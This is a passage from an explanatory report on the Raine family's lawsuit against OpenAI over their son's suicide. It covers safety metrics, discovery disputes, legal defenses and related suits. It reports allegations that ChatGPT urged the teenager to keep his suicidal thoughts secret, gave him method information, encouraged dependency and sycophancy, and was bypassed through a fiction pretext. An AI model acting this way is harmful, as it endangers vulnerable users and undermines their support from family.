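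The company said its safeguards for teenagers guide the model to "take extra care" with self-harm and with requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. The Raines allege that ChatGPT urged Adam to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family. Their lawyers had also criticized the phrase "extra care" in the February 2025 text. OpenAI promised stronger guardrails and referrals to real-world help, but it did not announce a return to automatic refusal, even for minors.

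In August 2026, OpenAI built these principles into a separate mode for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the mode applies automatically when users say they are 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. In this mode, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, welcomed the approach but had not yet tested it. They asked how quickly alerts now reach parents, how often the system misses a crisis, and how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. They also argued that most families never adopt parental controls, so even fast alerts may reach few parents.

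### What OpenAI's measurements show

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so the same rate would mean about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimate could change significantly.

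It also reported how well its models responded:

- On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the August version.
- Clinicians who compared 630 responses found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.
- In long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95 percent reliable.

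These results support Altman's claim of progress better than his claim that the serious problems were already under control. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the failure rates overstate the risk in ordinary use. But its automated tests measure whether responses meet the company's own standard, and the Raines dispute part of that standard, ChatGPT's duty to keep talking. The clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time across the mental health topics they reviewed, so even experts often differ on what a good answer is.

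The figure for long conversations also conflicts with Common Sense Media's finding four days earlier that safety features weaken as chats get longer. The tests may have covered different things, since OpenAI's published comparison concerned requests for self-harm instructions, while the nonprofit reported trouble when teenagers built elaborate scenarios or tried out different personas.

OpenAI's next results suggest that the problem was larger than "95 percent" implied. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, OpenAI reported that new training had improved safe responses by 50 percent in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. It did not give the starting rate. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it must have started at about 67 percent or lower, since it cannot exceed 100 percent. The earlier models would then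 have failed at least a third of the time on this test, which was probably harder than the one in October.

The May update also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. OpenAI reported a 39 percent improvement in safe responses with GPT-5.5 Instant on suicide and self-harm tests that spanned several conversations. The Raines had alleged that ChatGPT ignored the accumulated evidence of Adam's intent and assumed innocence with each new interaction, even though its memory feature stored personal details about him. The summaries show that OpenAI could build a remedy for this by 2026, but the Raines would have to show that something similar was feasible while Adam was using GPT-4o to use them as proof of a safer alternative design.

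## The memorial request, OpenAI's answer and the case since

On October 22, 2025, the day the family amended its complaint, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the family for records of Adam's memorial. The request was part of discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and testimony from the other.

### What OpenAI asked for

The newspaper had reviewed a document containing the request. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Makes Bizarre Demand of Family Whose Son Was Allegedly Killed* quotes OpenAI's request for "all documents relating to memorial services or events in the honor of the ...". The request covered videos, photographs, eulogies, invitation and attendance lists, and guestbooks. The Atlantic reported on November 10 that OpenAI had also asked for the names of people who had cared for or supervised Adam over five years.

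The exact dates of these requests are unclear. OpenAI must have made the memorial request by October 22, so its lawyers were probably responding to the August complaint rather than to the new allegations of intentional misconduct.

The family's lawyers called the request "unusual" and "intentional harassment", and suggested that OpenAI might subpoena everyone in Adam's life. Harrison Dupré reported similar reactions from outside the case. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote "What on earth", and the musician Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on how companies train AI, called the request "absolutely sickening".

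The legal news site Above the Law was just as scornful but conceded that the request had a coherent legal rationale. If the Raines claim that ChatGPT cut Adam off from friends and family, OpenAI has a reason to talk to those people. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* does allege that ChatGPT "actively worked to displace" Adam's connections with people he loved, even when he described feeling close to them. A guest list could identify friends, coaches or teachers who saw him in his last months and could say whether he had withdrawn.

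Eulogies might also be relevant to damages, since they could show how close the family was. California lets parents recover for the loss of a child's love and companionship. Photographs and videos of the memorial are the hardest part of the request to justify, because they would mostly show grief, and jurors may not award wrongful death damages for grief itself.

### The discovery standard

Section 2017.010 of California's Code of Civil Procedure generally lets a party in discovery obtain any unprivileged material relevant to the subject of the case, as long as it is admissible or "reasonably calculated" to lead to admissible evidence. OpenAI would only have to show that the names in a guestbook might lead to useful testimony, even if the guestbook itself were inadmissible.

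A party that receives a document request normally has 30 days to respond and can object to all or part of it. The requesting side must try to settle the dispute informally before it asks a judge to compel production, and it must show good cause for wanting the documents. The recipient can also seek a protective order against "unwarranted annoyance, embarrassment, or oppression." A judge must limit discovery when its burden or intrusiveness clearly outweighs the likelihood that it will produce admissible evidence.

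The Raines could also invoke the right to privacy in California's constitution, for themselves and for mourners who are not parties to the lawsuit. In *Williams v. Superior Court* (2017), the state's supreme court said someone raising this objection must show a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious intrusion. The judge then weighs the intrusion against the need for the information and considers whether the other side could get it in a less invasive way.

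OpenAI had less invasive options. It could have asked the Raines in writing to name Adam's close friends and relatives, then questioned those people under oath. Above the Law suggested looking at his social media instead. A judge might reasonably have ordered the family to provide a list of names while denying OpenAI's request for the recordings and eulogies.

The request for carers and supervisors is easier to defend. It covers years before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly. OpenAI later argued that his suicidal thoughts began in those years, and people who looked after him could confirm or contradict that.

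OpenAI did not immediately answer Harrison Dupré's questions about the memorial request and does not appear to have explained the request publicly since. In a December 2025 addition to its post on mental health litigation, OpenAI said it was "only seeking information that’s relevant to the case", without mentioning the memorial. It repeated the assurance in its February 2026 update.

It is also not publicly known whether OpenAI narrowed or withdrew the request, or whether a judge ruled on it. In February 2026 the court temporarily barred all discovery motions but required the two sides to keep negotiating over inadequate responses. They may have settled their dispute over the request privately.

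### Causation and the referrals to help

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. Gizmodo noted that the document was not yet on the court's website when the first reports appeared, so early accounts relied on the passages that news organizations quoted. Defendants usually plead every defense they might want later, because they risk losing any they omit, so the answer doesn't show which arguments OpenAI expects to win.

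OpenAI mainly argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to the Bloomberg report carried by Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI cites Adam's statements to the chatbot that he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, "for several years before he ever used ChatGPT."

If the chats support this, they complicate the Raines' account of a hopeful teenager whom ChatGPT drew into despair, but they would not defeat the claim on their own. In California, a defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in causing the harm but need not be the only one. A defendant is also responsible for harming someone who was already unusually vulnerable. A history of suicidal thoughts could even help the Raines, because a bad answer is more dangerous to someone with that history.

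The law on suicide is a bigger obstacle because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others are not legally responsible. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that someone who negligently causes a mental condition is liable for a resulting suicide only if the condition produced an uncontrollable impulse. The court was more willing to impose liability on a defendant who intended to cause serious mental distress.

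That distinction gives the Raines another reason to stress intent. But knowingly accepting a danger to users, as they allege OpenAI did, is not the same as intending to distress them. They may do better by arguing that ChatGPT directly supplied dangerous information and encouragement, rather than causing distress that later led to a suicide.

Edelson replied that OpenAI had ignored the family's evidence about the rushed launch and the changes to the Model Spec, and that it had no explanation for what ChatGPT wrote in the last hours of Adam's life. The evidence about the launch and the Model Spec concerns fault, and OpenAI could be at fault without having caused the death. Edelson's point about the last messages responds directly on causation, since they are the closest in time to the death.

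OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. This is useful evidence against punitive damages, because a company that consciously disregarded suicidal users would be less likely to train its product to refer them to a hotline. It also undercuts any suggestion that the 2024 guidance left ChatGPT able to offer only more conversation.

The number of referrals is less helpful to OpenAI on whether ChatGPT was safe. ChatGPT could have recommended a hotline 100 times and still have given Adam dangerous information in other messages, as the Raines allege. They also say it urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family, which would have worked against any advice to confide in someone he trusted. Each referral also suggests that ChatGPT was responding to signs of danger, so a long series of them supports the family's argument that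 OpenAI should have built in a stronger response. If the referrals became rarer as the conversations grew longer, that would fit OpenAI's own account of how its safeguards weaken.

### Misuse and the terms of use

OpenAI argues that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, including "unauthorised" and "unforeseeable" use, caused or contributed to the harm, according to a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Gizmodo lists three rules that OpenAI says he broke:

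- users under 18 need a parent's permission
- users may not use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm
- users may not bypass its safety measures

Edelson answered that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the very way the company had programmed it to act.

In California, misuse is a complete defense to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will struggle to show that, whatever its terms of use prohibited, because its May 2024 Model Spec already included sample replies to users who raise suicide. The published guidance helps the Raines more on this point than on their claim that OpenAI abolished a ban.

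The allegation that Adam bypassed safeguards is somewhat stronger, because he allegedly said he was creating a fictional character. But pretending to write fiction is a common and simple way to get around a chatbot's restrictions, so OpenAI could also have foreseen that. If jurors assigned Adam part of the blame, they could reduce the damages by his share without rejecting the claim.

OpenAI's terms also include a limitation of liability section, under which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information." That provision fits a user who acted on a false answer better than it fits this case, because the Raines object that ChatGPT provided the information on methods at all, whether or not it was accurate.

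The contract has other weaknesses as a defense. California's Family Code lets minors cancel most of their contracts, and their heirs can do so if they die. California courts have also refused to let manufacturers use contract terms to avoid strict liability for injuries to consumers. Under section 1668 of the Civil Code, a contract cannot excuse anyone from responsibility for fraud or willful injury, so proof of willful injury would defeat the limitation.

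### Section 230

OpenAI also invoked Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content, mainly by barring courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It does not cover content that a service itself created or developed, even in part.

ChatGPT's replies are difficult to describe as someone else's content because ChatGPT composes new sentences, whereas a social network displays what its users have written. During the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside Section 230 for this reason. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said it does not cover generative AI.

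OpenAI could respond that a language model answers a user's prompt by drawing on text that other people wrote. Courts have protected services that use neutral software to sort or summarize material from others. The argument would be strongest if ChatGPT had repeated a passage from an existing website, but it is much weaker for the personal messages at the center of this case, such as the one about Adam's brother, because no third party could have written them.

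The Raines' second response is that they are suing over the design of a product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents whose sons died in a crash to sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The court reasoned that the claim concerned Snap's own design and did not treat the company as a publisher. The Raines' claims about memory, flattery and the lack of automatic shutdowns are similar. Their claims about particular answers are closer to publishing, so they depend more on showing that OpenAI created the content.

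### The chat logs

On the day it filed its answer, OpenAI defended its approach in a post on mental health litigation. It said the answer included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances", and that it had quoted little of the sensitive evidence publicly. It gave the court the chat transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them.

Sealing protects Adam's privacy, but it also keeps outsiders from checking each side's most important claims. They can't see whether the referrals came before or after the dangerous replies, or what Adam said about earlier years.

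OpenAI reported on December 17 that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and said it would follow the court's decision. The family's choice makes it harder to argue that they are hiding the context of the passages they quoted. California courts generally presume that their records are open, and a judge can seal one only after finding that a specific interest outweighs the public's right to see it.

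### Coordination with other cases

In November 2025, seven other sets of plaintiffs asked for a single judge to manage their cases and the Raines'. They argued in their petition that the eight suits involved the same defendants and product, and would require "terabytes" of electronic evidence. OpenAI supported the petition. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it.

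Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition after a hearing on January 30, 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026), dated February 3, covers twelve cases: five from San Francisco, five from Los Angeles, and one each from San Diego and Alameda counties. They became the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, then ordered coordination and placed the cases in San Francisco.

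Published counts of the original group differ. *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026) gives 13, perhaps including a suit that Murphy left out because he had no proof of proper notice. *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) describes an "initial batch" of ten in March.

The order immediately held up the Raines' case, which was among the earliest and in which OpenAI had already answered the complaint. Murphy barred discovery motions and paused all the cases until a coordination judge took over. The pause made OpenAI's own pending motion for a stay unnecessary.

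In the longer run, the Raines may lose some control over strategy. OpenAI said in February that it expected the court to choose a lead lawyer for all the plaintiffs. But the families could share the cost of obtaining OpenAI's records, including any that explain the two revisions of the Model Spec. A single judge would probably also decide common questions, such as Section 230, for all the cases. The petitioners expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses in every case and noted that appeals courts had said little about such claims.

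### Later suits and the Model Spec argument

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against the company on October 13 and 14, 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The ninth complaint is a proposed federal class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel, who had already filed a dozen suits, filed the other four and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding. One of the four concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

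Many later plaintiffs argue, as the Raines do, that ChatGPT is a defective product. The coordination petition describes ChatGPT's "persistent memory", "anthropomorphic mannerisms" and "heightened sycophancy" in the same words as the Raines' amended complaint. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also pleads design defect and failure to warn, under strict liability and negligence.

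It is less clear how many have adopted the argument about the Model Spec. The petition opens with a summary of what the eight cases have in common, which lists inadequate testing, missing warnings and features that foster dependency, but not the revised guidance. Tech Justice Law's *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) comes closer to the argument. Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman who says ChatGPT caused his mental health crisis, alleges that he did not know how OpenAI had changed the product's design between 2023 and May 2025. That supports a claim that OpenAI should have warned him, which does not require proof that a particular edit to the Model Spec was malicious.

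Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, has continued to allege deliberate choices by executives. In suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, his clients claim that OpenAI's safety team wanted to refer the attacker's account to the authorities, but that officials responsible for public relations, including global affairs chief Chris Lehane, overruled the team. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this account. The allegation is more specific than the Raines' claim about the Model Spec because it names an executive and a warning he allegedly rejected. That detail would help the plaintiffs seek punitive damages.

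In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI is liable. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg did not think the state cases would resolve every claim. OpenAI therefore has to defend itself in federal court while the state cases continue, and judges in the two systems could reach different conclusions about similar defenses.

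The Raines' case apparently still had no trial date or ruling on its merits in early December 2026. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.
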